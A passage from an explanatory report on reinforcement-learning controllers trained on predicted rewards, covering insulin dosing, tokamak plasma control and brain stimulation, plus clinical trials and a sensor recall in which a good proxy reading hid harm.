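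Predicted rewards looked better when added up for each patient than they did individually. The totals had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of glucose readings in range, and 0.73 in the external test set. Wang and colleagues conclude that the patient model can serve as a practice environment. But the correlation was measured only on doses that doctors had chosen. A model could achieve it by identifying patients whose glucose is hard to control, and still mispredict the effect of a different dose.

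The training method limits the damage from such errors. It adds up three losses with equal weight:

- one favours recorded doses that were followed by high measured rewards,
- one favours the policy's own doses when the patient model predicts high rewards for them,
- one penalises any difference between the policy's dose and the clinician's.

The program also uses predicted rewards after training, to plan the next day's doses. It searches through possible sequences, keeps the ten with the highest predicted value at each step, and recommends the best.

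The finished policy's doses differed from the clinicians' by 1.10 units on average, and by 1.20 in the external test set. This difference measures how closely the policy imitated the clinicians, so a policy that copied every prescription would score zero, yet Wang and colleagues present the small difference as a sign of superior dosing. They also report that glucose control was best in patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same pattern for sepsis policies that chose doses at random.

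Training RL-DITR to stay close to clinicians' doses makes it safer to try, because the patient model was trained on similar behaviour. It also makes it hard to tell how much the predicted rewards contributed.

### From expert review to sixteen patients

Researchers tested RL-DITR in stages. In the first, a panel of three specialists set reference doses for 226 injections given to 40 past patients. RL-DITR's doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for doctors with four to seven years' experience and 0.95 for senior doctors.

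The next test took place at a hospital that had supplied no training data. Specialists compared RL-DITR's plans with those of the treating doctors without knowing which was which. They preferred RL-DITR's plan in 64.2% of comparisons, and in 65.8% when they repeated the review at least two weeks later. Endocrinologists then judged 40 live recommendations at the bedside and, on a second review, adopted 77.5%.

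All these stages measure doctors' opinions. They are a good way to catch unacceptable doses before a patient receives them, but they can't show that a dose most doctors would reject is better. Finding such doses is the main benefit a learned policy might offer.

The trial ran from June to October 2022. RL-DITR recommended insulin doses for 16 patients for up to five days, and a physician reviewed the doses twice a day and could reject them. Physicians adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. Mean finger-prick glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 mmol/L in the last 24. On a continuous sensor, time in range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, while time below 3.9 mmol/L hardly changed (1.2% and 1.3%). No patient had severe hypoglycemia, although with 16 patients this is compatible with a true risk as high as 17% per patient.

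All sixteen patients followed RL-DITR, so the trial had no control group. Most would probably have improved without RL-DITR, because they were eating standard hospital meals and were under the care of a specialist ward that had admitted them to lower their glucose. When planning the trial, Wang and colleagues used earlier studies and the hospital's own patients to estimate that clinicians adjusting insulin themselves would lower mean glucose by 2.5 mmol/L from a starting level of 11. RL-DITR's patients improved by the same amount. This is consistent with RL-DITR dosing about as well as clinicians do, but it can't establish that, because the estimate comes from other patients at other times.

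### A randomised trial of a related system

A trial from the same hospital did include a control group. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 149 inpatients with type 2 diabetes to have their insulin adjusted by a program called iNCDSS or by senior endocrinologists. Over five days, patients' glucose was in the target range for an average of 76.4% of the time with the program and 73.6% with the specialists. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points. This met the criterion the researchers had set beforehand, under which the program would count as no worse if the lower end stayed above −6. Time with low glucose was similar in both groups, and no patient had a severe low.

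Ying and colleagues' trial of iNCDSS is probably not the trial that RL-DITR needed, although several people worked on both systems. Ying and colleagues don't mention reinforcement learning, and they cite a different 2023 study as the source of iNCDSS. They also began screening patients in October 2021, eight months before the RL-DITR trial started. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials that includes this one, warns that "AI-assisted" covers quite different computing methods.

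The trial is good evidence that a program can recommend insulin doses as well as specialists can over five days on a specialist ward. Physicians reviewed every dose, but they adopted 752 of 760 recommendations, so their corrections can't explain much of the result. No randomised trial has tested whether RL-DITR, whose policy was trained on predicted rewards, would do as well.

### Steering a plasma away from instability

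In a tokamak, the magnetic field holds the plasma in with nested surfaces, like the layers of an onion. In a *tearing instability*, some of these surfaces break and rejoin in a different shape. Heat then escapes, and the plasma may collapse altogether, which physicists call a disruption. Even a few disruptions could permanently damage ITER, the giant tokamak that 35 nations are building. Higher plasma pressure gives more fusion power but usually makes tearing more likely, so operators want the highest pressure that stays stable.

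Physics codes that calculate this stability are too slow to use during a run. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, instead used a network trained on past runs of the DIII-D tokamak. From the present state of the plasma and the proposed settings, it predicts two things 25 milliseconds ahead: the normalised pressure, and the "tearability", a number between 0 and 1 for how likely tearing is. Both enter the reward:

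reward = predicted pressure, if predicted tearability is below k

reward = k − predicted tearability, otherwise

The team trained controllers with the threshold k at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. Lower values make a controller more cautious.

If k is 0.5 and the predicted pressure is 2.0, the reward is 2.0 at a tearability of 0.49 and −0.01 at 0.51. This sudden drop makes stability the priority, but it also means a small prediction error near the threshold can eliminate the whole reward. Seo and colleagues estimate that a 10% error in the measured electron density changes tearability by about 20% on average, enough to move it from 0.45 to 0.54.

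The training avoided a major weakness of learned simulators, having to build on their own earlier predictions. Each step started from plasma profiles recorded in a real experiment, and the network predicted only the next 25 milliseconds. The team added random noise to the controller's actions, as Shi and colleagues did in the fusion experiment where noise ruined the policies. Here the noise couldn't push a simulated plasma steadily further from the data, because each step began from a new recording. But the reward ignored anything that happened more than 25 milliseconds after an action.

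On the machine, the controller read five profiles of the plasma, including its temperature, density and rotation. It set just two things, the total power of the heating beams and the shape of the upper part of the plasma. The paper describes these discharges, as fusion researchers call single runs of the machine:

| Discharge | Control | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 193266 | Conventional, pressure target 1.7 | Stable |
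| 193273 | Conventional, pressure target 2.3 | Tearing at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
| 193277 | Learned, k = 0.2 | Large instability at 5.5 s, disruption |
| 193280 | Learned, k = 0.5 | No disruptive instability before the planned end |
| 193281 | Learned, k = 0.7 | No disruptive instability before the planned end |
| 193282 | Learned, with added radio-frequency heating | Separate fault in controlling the plasma current at 3.1 s, later disruption |

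### Why the most cautious controller failed

With k at 0.2, the controller had learned to cut beam power at small signs of danger. It repeatedly cut power to the minimum that the machine's control system enforced to keep the plasma from dropping out of its high-performance state. The training had not included this minimum.

By the predictor's later estimate, the plasma looked very safe until 5 seconds. About 300 milliseconds before the disruption, the predicted tearability rose, and the controller tried to reduce the power further. The predicted reward had pushed the controller in the direction the designers intended, but the power was already at its minimum.

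Applying the minimum during training would be an easy correction. A controller trained with it could have learned to rely more on the plasma's shape, or to keep some power in reserve. Less power might not have saved this plasma, though, because Seo and colleagues note that lowering the pressure can cause tearing in some conditions.

### What the instruments recorded and what the predictor estimated

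Magnetic sensors recorded whether the plasma tore, and other instruments recorded its pressure and the beam power. These measurements show that two discharges under learned control lasted to the planned end, and that the k = 0.5 discharge achieved more pressure over time than the stable conventional one.

The tearability curves come from the predictor, which the researchers ran on the recorded data after the experiment. From these curves, they report that the k = 0.5 controller kept tearability just below 0.5, and that a warning would have been possible 200 milliseconds before the conventional discharge tore. The same predictor supplied the rewards in training, so a controller that had learned to exploit the predictor's errors would also produce a low curve. In a further test on 1,000 recorded plasma states, the controller lowered predicted tearability in 98.6% of the unstable ones. This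 confirms that training worked as intended, but does not show that any of those plasmas would have become more stable.

The sensors can't measure what would have happened under conventional control at the same moment. In the same session, every discharge run before the switch to learned controllers disrupted, except the low-pressure one, and only two disrupted afterwards. This is encouraging, but the team didn't alternate the two kinds of control or assign them at random, so other changes during the session could have contributed. Seo and colleagues argue that each discharge counts for more than a single data point because it contains many control decisions. This is unconvincing for disruptions, because a discharge either disrupts or doesn't, and decisions within one plasma are not independent tests.

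### Later controllers on the same machine

The group's next tearing controller kept a learned predictor but had no learned policy. *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers*, by Rothstein, Seo and colleagues, describes how it divides the machine's gyrotrons, which heat the plasma with microwaves, between two jobs. Normally they drive electric current across a broad region. When the predicted probability of tearing crosses a preset threshold, the controller aims a gyrotron at the surface where tearing would start. In the experiments, the controller suppressed tearing that usually affects this kind of plasma and kept the pressure higher than in a discharge without it.

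In an example of the rule from *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025), one gyrotron switches at a probability of 10%, a second at 20%, and so on. A filter smooths the probability so that one bad reading doesn't move the beams. A wrong prediction can still aim a gyrotron at the wrong place. But no training process searches for settings with wrongly favourable predictions, so this design avoids the exploitation that comes with training a policy on predictions.

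Work on reinforcement learning continues at DIII-D. The same paper describes a controller that requests three heating powers to reach a target pressure and create layers in the plasma that hold heat in. It learned in RAPTOR, a physics code, rather than in a simulator built from a network fitted to old discharges.

The software that runs these controllers checks whether sensor readings are plausible and recent, and a controller sends no command if an input it needs is faulty. If two controllers send conflicting commands, neither takes effect. Fixed limits then apply to every command. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* acknowledges that doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggests that future versions could shut the plasma down in a controlled way instead.

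### Controlling how a plasma rotates

A plasma rotates around the ring, usually faster at its core than at its edge, and this pattern affects its stability. Conventional controllers regulate the average rotation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to control the whole pattern, using records of about 18,000 DIII-D discharges and no physics simulator.

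They first trained 25 networks to predict the plasma's state 20 milliseconds ahead. For each simulated discharge, they picked one network at random and repeatedly fed its predictions back in as input. The policy adjusted beam power, beam torque, gas flow and microwave heating. The reward was the negative squared difference between the target and simulated rotation, summed over 33 points. As in GUIDE, this is a fixed formula applied to predicted states.

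The researchers took each target from another discharge in the same session because a random target might be physically impossible for a given plasma.

They then compared 13 training methods on simulated versions of three past discharges. The table shows the typical tracking error for eight of the methods (lower is better).

| Method | How it learned | Error |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | In the learned simulator, with no penalty for uncertainty | 29.50 |
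| EDAC | From the records, cautiously | 32.07 |
| MOBILE | In the learned simulator, with an uncertainty penalty | 32.99 |
| Imitation | By copying recorded actions | 36.48 |
| RAMBO | Against an adversarial simulator | 40.05 |
| CQL | From the records, cautiously | 80.79 |
| MOPO | In the learned simulator, with an uncertainty penalty | 84.63 |
| ROMBRL | Against an adversarial simulator | 91.44 |

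PPO, a standard method, performed best. Of the other methods, only EDAC and MOBILE beat imitation. Sonker and colleagues conclude that the penalties made the other policies too cautious, and they chose PPO for the fusion machine.

However, the comparison favoured PPO. The test environment averaged the predictions of the same 25 networks at every step, so a policy could score well by exploiting errors that all 25 share. A cautious method gives up some simulated performance to avoid failures on the real machine, and this test could measure the lost performance but not the avoided failures. PPO had some protection, because a policy that relied on an error unique to one network would have done badly in simulated discharges run by the others.

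ROMBRL's last place is also odd, because it came first in its developers' tokamak tests, with CQL second. Those tests also ran on networks trained on DIII-D data. The tasks and settings differed, but such a complete reversal suggests that a ranking from one learned simulator may not hold even in another.

### The rotation controller on the machine

Sonker and colleagues report one discharge under the trained policy. The controller took over at 1.5 seconds and quickly adjusted the beam torque to bring the rotation towards the first target. When the target dropped at 3 seconds, the controller slightly reduced the torque, slightly raised the beam power and sharply increased the gas flow, and the rotation fell.

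These actions make physical sense, since new gas particles start out slow and hold the plasma back. But the researchers doubt that the gas alone could have caused such a large change, and the torque soon returned to about its earlier level. They suggest that a brief disturbance moved the plasma into a slower state and it stayed there. If so, some of the apparent tracking was luck, although the controller held its settings once the rotation was near the target.

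At 4.5 seconds the target changed to a pattern close to the existing one, and the rotation near the core then jumped. The team looked for known instabilities that could explain the jump but found no clear evidence of any. At about 5.2 seconds the rotation moved back towards the target without help from the controller. There was a steady gap between the target and measured rotation throughout.

In the learned simulator, the same policy tracked the same kind of target noticeably better. One reason is that the networks had learned from smooth profiles that a program fits after each discharge, while in a live run the policy has to use much noisier quick estimates from another network. The researchers had tried training on the live estimates, but the noise kept the model from learning well. The simulator also left out delays between a command and its effect. The machine had changed over the decade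 or more that the records cover, and some of its heating equipment had problems that day.

The run shows that a policy trained only on old records and predictions can operate a real tokamak and respond to new targets in roughly the right direction. It doesn't show whether caution would have helped, because none of the cautious policies ran on the machine.

### Stimulation controllers in four patients

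SEA-DBS has been tested only in simulation, but Gao and colleagues tested learned stimulation controllers in people with Parkinson's disease. They trained their policies on rewards computed from measured beta power, then used predictions to choose the most promising policies for their limited clinic time. A learned model of each patient simulated sessions under each candidate policy and estimated how well it would perform.

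The data came from the patients' own monthly visits. Early sessions used random stimulation strengths between a safe minimum and the strength the patient's clinicians had set. Randomizing is a major advantage over using hospital records because it avoids confounding by how ill a patient is. It was possible only because a few minutes of weaker stimulation is a tolerable risk, unlike a wrong vasopressor dose in sepsis.

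Between visits, the team trained new policies on all of a patient's data or refined the best earlier ones. At the next visit they tested two to four policies, separated by sessions of ordinary constant stimulation. Sessions lasted 5 to 20 minutes, and the controller adjusted the stimulation strength every two seconds under close clinical supervision.

The learned policies used 20% to 55% less stimulation energy than constant stimulation, a statistically significant saving in all four patients. Some saving was guaranteed because the policies could never exceed the usual strength. Symptom control matters more, and most comparisons of beta power, hand movement, tremor and the patients' own ratings found no significant difference from constant stimulation. Gao and colleagues interpret this as equally good control, but the evidence is weak. Each patient spent only 80 to 182 minutes on each kind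 of controller, so the comparisons could easily have missed a moderate loss of benefit. Ying and colleagues, by contrast, set a limit in advance on how much worse their program could perform and recruited enough patients to test whether it stayed within that limit.

The learned patient models generally ranked six policies per patient more accurately than two methods that weight past sessions. This is an encouraging use of prediction because the clinic then measures how the chosen policy performs. A mistake takes up a supervised session of a few minutes, and the measurements become training data.

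### Narrow actions and few runs

The four projects differ in almost everything except how tightly people restricted the controllers.

| System | What the policy could change | What could overrule it | Measurements while running | Real use described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-DITR | Insulin dose | A physician, twice a day | Glucose, seven times a day | 16 patients, up to 5 days each |
| Tearing avoidance | Beam power and plasma shape | Limits in the machine's control system | Five plasma profiles | 4 discharges |
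| Rotation control | Beam power and torque, gas, microwave heating | Limits in the machine's control system | Estimated rotation profile | 1 discharge |
| Brain stimulation | Strength, up to the usual setting | Supervising clinicians | Beta power, every 2 seconds | 4 patients, about 15 hours in total |

Imperfect models were probably good enough largely because measurements were frequent. On a ward or a tokamak, prediction errors don't build up as they do in a rollout, because the policy chooses each action from a new reading of the patient's or plasma's actual state. A patient model that is wrong by 2.13 mmol/L can still help choose tomorrow's doses if a nurse measures glucose seven times a day, but it would be useless for planning a week of insulin without checking. This protection covers only what the sensors measure, so it would not help a patient who felt worse while beta power looked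 fine.

The restrictions make the tests safer but also make their results harder to interpret. Doctors could reject RL-DITR's worst suggestions, and its training had already pulled it towards their usual doses. On DIII-D, a limit meant to protect the plasma's performance stopped the most cautious controller from taking the action it needed. None of these projects trained the same policy with and without predicted rewards and then tested both versions on the real system, so their good results can't show how much the predictions helped.

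## Clinical trials and device faults in which a good reading hid harm

The trial of RL-DITR measured glucose for up to five days, and the Parkinson's patients tried learned policies in sessions of 5 to 20 minutes. Tests this short can't show whether patients live longer. For decades, medical researchers who can't wait for deaths or heart attacks have often measured a *surrogate endpoint* instead. This is a proxy, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that is quicker, cheaper or less invasive to measure than the outcome patients care about. Some large trials measured both, and in a few the proxy improved while more patients died.

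No algorithm searched for treatments that would improve the reading in these trials, so they can't show how often a trained policy would exploit a proxy. Doctors learn how a proxy relates to the outcome by following patients under existing treatments, and that relation can fail under a new treatment even if nobody is trying to game the measurement. This lesson also applies to a policy trained on the proxy, because the policy relies on the same relation.

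### Drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These survivors are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. According to Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, US doctors gave two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, to more than 250,000 patients a year.

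The *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) describes an unusually direct test of whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. The trial recruited 2,309 heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. They first tried up to three drugs while a portable recorder counted the beats. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only these patients, who had all responded well as judged by the proxy, entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo.

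After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. In the final count, which NEJM Journal Watch summarises, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Two-thirds of the deaths were due to arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

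The live tests of learned controllers are too small and short to detect even harm on this scale. If the extra deaths in CAST were spread evenly over the ten months, the same rate would produce about 0.01 extra deaths in a trial like RL-DITR's, which treated 16 patients for five days.

The trial continued with the third drug, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the investigators changed the protocol to enrol patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias, who presumably had more to gain from suppression. They stopped this second trial too, after more patients died or had cardiac arrests on the drug than off it. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that treated patients had arrhythmias and interruptions of the heart's blood supply about as often as untreated patients, but died of them more often. If that is right, a recorder that counted heartbeats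 could not have detected the danger in advance.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review from May 2026, accepts the trial's result and the warning that US regulators put on flecainide's label. But it argues that doctors extended the finding too far, to patients the trial had not studied, who had inherited heart muscle disease, thickened hearts or stable coronary disease. This is a reasonable objection to treating flecainide as dangerous for everyone. Suppressing extra heartbeats was still a poor proxy for benefit in heart attack survivors, because all three drugs that suppressed them did harm.

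### Lower blood glucose and more deaths

ACCORD tested HbA1c, a proxy much closer to the ones insulin controllers use. HbA1c is the percentage of haemoglobin that has glucose attached to it, and reflects average blood glucose over the past two or three months. People with diabetes have more heart disease when their HbA1c is high, so it seemed likely that lowering it to nearly normal would prevent some of that disease.

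The trial enrolled 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes at 77 sites in the United States and Canada. *Significantly Increased Risk of All-Cause Mortality Among Type 2 Diabetes Patients* describes them as between 40 and 79 years old, with cardiovascular disease or a high risk of it. Patients were randomly assigned to intensive treatment, which aimed for an HbA1c below 6.0%, or standard treatment, which aimed for 7.0% to 7.9%. Intensive treatment lowered this proxy to a median of 6.4%, compared with 7.5% in the standard group.

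The investigators ended intensive treatment after about three and a half years, when 257 people (about 5%) in the intensive group and 203 (about 4%) in the standard group had died. *Does intensive therapy of type 2 diabetes help or harm?*, a 2008 commentary, nevertheless concluded that the trial should not substantially change how doctors lower glucose.

Two other large trials give some support to that view. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* compares them with ACCORD. Where the table has two figures, the first is for the intensive group.

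| | ACCORD | ADVANCE | VADT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,251 | 11,140 | 1,791 |
| Median HbA1c at entry | 8.1% | 7.2% | 9.5% |
| Median HbA1c at the end | 6.4% and 7.5% | 6.4% and 7.0% | 6.9% and 8.4% |
| Deaths, intensive compared with standard | 22% higher (p = 0.04) | 7% lower (not significant) | 6.5% higher (not significant) |
| Patients with severe low glucose | 16.2% and 5.1% | 2.7% and 1.0% | 21.1% and 9.9% |

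ADVANCE reached the same median HbA1c as ACCORD without extra deaths, so the level itself probably didn't cause the extra deaths in ACCORD. Patients in ADVANCE started closer to the target and had far fewer episodes of severe low blood sugar. ACCORD's result could also be partly due to chance, since a p-value of 0.04 is not strong evidence and neither of the other trials found a significant increase in deaths.

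The more secure finding is that the expected benefit was missing. *Glycemia and Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* reports that cardiovascular events were 6% to 13% less common with intensive treatment in these trials, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Years of lower glucose in more than 11,000 people had at most a small effect on the outcome the investigators most wanted to change.

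Later analyses of ACCORD don't fit well with the obvious explanation for its extra deaths, that severely low blood glucose caused them. NEJM Journal Watch reports that doctors could attribute few of the deaths to low glucose. *Different levels of hypoglycemia in patients with type 2 diabetes* reports that, among patients who had had a severe low, annual mortality was higher in the standard group than in the intensive group. *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk*, a review from February 2026, still lists severe lows as the suspected cause of the extra deaths.

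NEJM Journal Watch also describes an analysis in which intensive treatment carried extra risk only for patients whose HbA1c stayed above 7% on average. Doctors kept trying to lower the proxy in these patients and did not succeed. Randomisation doesn't rule out other explanations for the difference, because patients who respond poorly to treatment may be sicker in other ways. But if the analysis is right, the harm came from the effort to reach the target, for example from adding drugs and raising doses. A reward based only on glucose levels doesn't measure that effort, so a controller trained on it would receive no penalty for extra drugs.

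### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, gave the name *surrogate paradox* to cases in which a treatment improves the proxy, a better proxy improves the outcome, and the treatment still makes the outcome worse. A drug for extra heartbeats, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen:

| | Deaths among patients with few extra beats | Deaths among patients with many | All deaths |
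|---|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 20 of 500 (4%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 70 of 1,000 (7%) |
| With the drug | 81 of 900 (9%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 96 of 1,000 (9.6%) |

The drug moves 400 patients from many extra beats to few. Suppose this change lowers each of those patients' risk of death by 6 percentage points, preventing 24 deaths. But the drug also has a toxic effect that adds 5 points to everyone's risk and causes 50 deaths. Deaths rise by 26, even though the drug improves the proxy and patients with few beats do better in both rows.

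A reward model trained on untreated patients, whose only input was the number of beats, would predict 46 deaths with the drug (4% of 900 plus 10% of 100). It would be exactly right about untreated patients but would predict 50 too few deaths among treated ones. In the sepsis records, the problem was that doctors gave stronger treatment to sicker patients. Here, random assignment would not help if the trial counted only heartbeats, because the drug's toxic effect doesn't change the count.

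CAST may have been a real case of the paradox, depending on whether suppressing extra beats is beneficial in itself. Nobody has established this, because the trial suppressed them only with drugs that had other effects.

### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test for a surrogate. Its central condition is that once the proxy is known, knowing which treatment the patient received gives no further information about the outcome:

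probability of the outcome, given proxy and treatment = probability of the outcome, given proxy alone

The proxy must also be related to the outcome, and the treatment must affect the proxy. If all these conditions hold, the whole effect of the treatment on the outcome shows up in the proxy.

The table shows why correlation isn't enough. To find a correlation, a researcher compares the two columns within a row. Among untreated patients, 4% of those with few beats died, compared with 10% of those with many. To test Prentice's condition, the researcher compares the two rows within a column. Among patients with few beats, 4% died without the drug and 9% died with it, so the condition fails, however strong the correlation within each row. The correlations between beta power and symptoms, and between treatment cost and health risk in the glucose simulator, are comparisons of the first kind.

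Even a proxy that meets the condition can mislead if researchers look only at its average. Suppose a health score can be 0, 1 or 2, with a risk of death of 10%, 2% or 1% respectively, and treatment affects that risk only by changing the score.

| | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Average score | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 100 | 800 | 100 | 1.0 | 27 |
| Treated | 300 | 100 | 600 | 1.3 | 38 |

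The treatment raises the average score by helping 500 patients reach a score of 2, where there is little left to gain, but it pushes 200 into the dangerous group. A controller rewarded for the average score would choose it. Glucose rewards carry the same risk if they give too much weight to small improvements near the middle of the range relative to avoiding a severe low.

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a 2024 guideline, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. One difficulty is that a trial can't prove that a treatment has no remaining effect, only that any remaining effect is probably small, and even that takes many patients. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers conditions that researchers can check against observed data. These conditions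 concern the average effect. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) points to separate work on individuals, since a treatment can harm some of them while their own proxy improves.

Checks of this kind also need data on the outcome. In *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) consider a common situation in which an earlier study measured both the proxy and the outcome, but a new study measures only the proxy. Even if the proxy passed every test in the first study, patients in the second are protected only if the relation between proxy and outcome stays the same. Hsiao and colleagues ask how far that relation would have to change before the new treatment became harmful. If a slight change is enough, a good result on the proxy is weak evidence. Designers of a newly trained policy face the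 same problem as researchers in the second study, because they have the proxy but no outcomes yet.

### Other ways a proxy can fail

A toxic side effect is one explanation among several. Fleming and Powers collect trials in which a plausible proxy failed for quite different reasons.

Sometimes a third factor drives both the proxy and the outcome. Pregnant women with HIV are more likely to infect their babies if they have few CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. The amount of virus in the mother's blood affects both her CD4 count and the risk of infecting the baby, so a drug that raised the count without reducing the virus would not protect the baby.

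A proxy can also miss part of how a treatment works. In a Swedish trial of two whooping cough vaccines, one prevented 85% of cases and the other 58%. The less effective vaccine scored higher on two leading antibody measures, probably because the more effective one also triggered immune responses that those measures left out.

Researchers comparing two clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks were misled by when they measured blood flow. After 90 minutes, reteplase had restored good flow in 60% of patients, compared with 45% for alteplase. But in a trial of 15,000 patients, this large advantage did not lead to fewer deaths. Deaths within 30 days were slightly more common with reteplase (7.43% against 7.22%), though the difference is small enough to be chance. When researchers went back to the earlier blood-flow data, they found that reteplase had been behind at 30 minutes, with good flow in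 27% of patients against 39%. A controller that receives its reward at a fixed delay could miss an earlier difference in the same way.

Proxies can also miss a benefit. In a trial for a rare immune disorder, interferon reduced serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on the laboratory measures that researchers had considered using as the main outcome. A policy trained on those measures would not have learned to favour the drug.

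### A surrogate that has held up

Surrogates can still be useful despite these failures. Fleming and Powers, for example, classify blood pressure as a validated surrogate for several classes of blood pressure drugs, which means trials have shown that a substantial effect on blood pressure reliably predicts a benefit to patients.

The variety of drugs matters because a single drug that lowered both blood pressure and the number of strokes might have prevented the strokes in some other way. It's much less likely that several classes of drug, which work in different ways and have different side effects, would all prevent strokes for reasons unrelated to blood pressure. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* calls for this kind of evidence, which compares treatment effects across trials to see whether a larger effect on the proxy goes with a larger effect on survival. A correlation between patients in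 a single trial can't show this.

ACCORD also tested intensive blood pressure control, which did not reduce cardiovascular disease. A proxy such as blood pressure can be reliable over the range that earlier trials covered, but pushing it further can bring little or no benefit.

A proxy can also be valid for one outcome and poor for another. Fleming and Powers accept HbA1c as a surrogate for damage to small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes and kidneys, but the ACCORD investigators were trying to prevent heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. There may therefore be good evidence that an insulin controller that keeps glucose in range protects a patient's sight, but much weaker evidence that it prolongs the patient's life.

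Supporters of surrogates can argue that waiting for outcome data would delay useful drugs. Hsiao and colleagues give the example of Jardiance, a diabetes drug that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved because it lowered blood glucose. Two years later, results showed that it also reduced cardiovascular deaths, so patients had benefited from the early approval. But intensive glucose lowering did little for the heart in the three trials, so Jardiance probably helped mainly in some other way, and its success is poor evidence for glucose as a proxy. The FDA also approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because it cleared plaque from the brain. Hsiao and colleagues report that later results showed no effect on how patients fared, and the manufacturer withdrew it.

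The best-supported use of a proxy in a controller is therefore to adjust a familiar treatment within the range that trials have covered.

### Glucose sensors that read too low

A well-validated proxy doesn't help if the instrument measures it wrongly. On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors, which people with diabetes wear, could give readings below the wearer's actual glucose level. The company traced the fault to one production line and said it had fixed the cause. About 3 million sensors in the United States came from that line, though not all were necessarily faulty, and about half had already been used or had expired.

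Abbott had received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide, 57 of them in the United States, and seven deaths, all outside the United States. By 7 January 2026, reported serious injuries had risen to 860 and reported deaths were still at seven, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. In February the FDA classified the recall as Class I, its most serious category. The reports cover harm potentially associated with the fault, so they don't establish that a sensor caused each injury. The increase may also reflect people reporting older incidents after hearing about the problem.

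A false low is dangerous because it prompts the patient to raise their glucose when it may already be high. Suppose someone's glucose is 250 mg/dL and the sensor shows 65. The person eats sugar and skips or delays insulin, and their glucose rises further. If the sensor keeps reading low, the person may repeat the mistake for days. Someone with type 1 diabetes who goes without enough insulin can develop ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that can be fatal.

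The same problem would affect both a learning controller's state and its reward, because one sensor supplies both. Suppose a sensor always reads 60 mg/dL too low. When the patient's glucose is a healthy 125, the sensor shows 65, and GUIDE's formula gives a penalty of 35 points. If the controller withholds insulin until the real glucose reaches 185, the sensor shows 125 and the reward rises to the maximum of 100, although the formula would give a penalty of 10 points for the true value. Training on these rewards would teach the controller to keep glucose too high, and its reported time in range would look excellent.

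Averaging more readings from the same sensor would not remove this error, because it is constant. A reward model trained on those readings would reproduce the error, as it would any other fault of the sensor.

People noticed the fault because they had information besides the sensor's readings. Abbott's *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE CORRECTION* page says the company learned of the fault from users who reported incorrect low readings. It advises people to check with a blood glucose meter, which tests a drop of blood, whenever the sensor doesn't match their symptoms or expectations. This works only if someone is in a position to notice the mismatch. Abbott's *Frequently Asked Questions* also cover people whose sensors are connected to automated insulin pumps, where a false low could reduce the insulin dose without the patient deciding anything.

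In a separate notice, Abbott warned that a small number of Libre 3 sensors might read too high. A person or pump that responds to a false high gives insulin the patient doesn't need.

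## How to check predicted rewards against real measurements

Abbott learned of its faulty sensors from users who noticed that the readings were wrong. Developers who train a controller on predicted rewards need to plan real measurements before and after release, rather than rely on someone noticing errors. A few hundred measurements from well-chosen cases can reveal a moderate bias in millions of predictions, but detecting rare harms takes far more.

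### From old records to live use

Zhao arranges the evidence for a learned healthcare policy as a ladder of six rungs. The last column applies each rung to predicted rewards.

| Rung | Question | Check on the predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the decision problem make clinical sense? | Ask clinicians and patients whether the reward reflects what they want |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Count how often doctors took the actions the policy recommends |
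| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Compare predictions with measurements kept out of training |
| Stress testing | Does it survive plausible changes? | Run the policy in an independent simulator |
| Prospective study | Does it help in practice? | Run it silently, then in a limited trial |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Keep measuring on a schedule |

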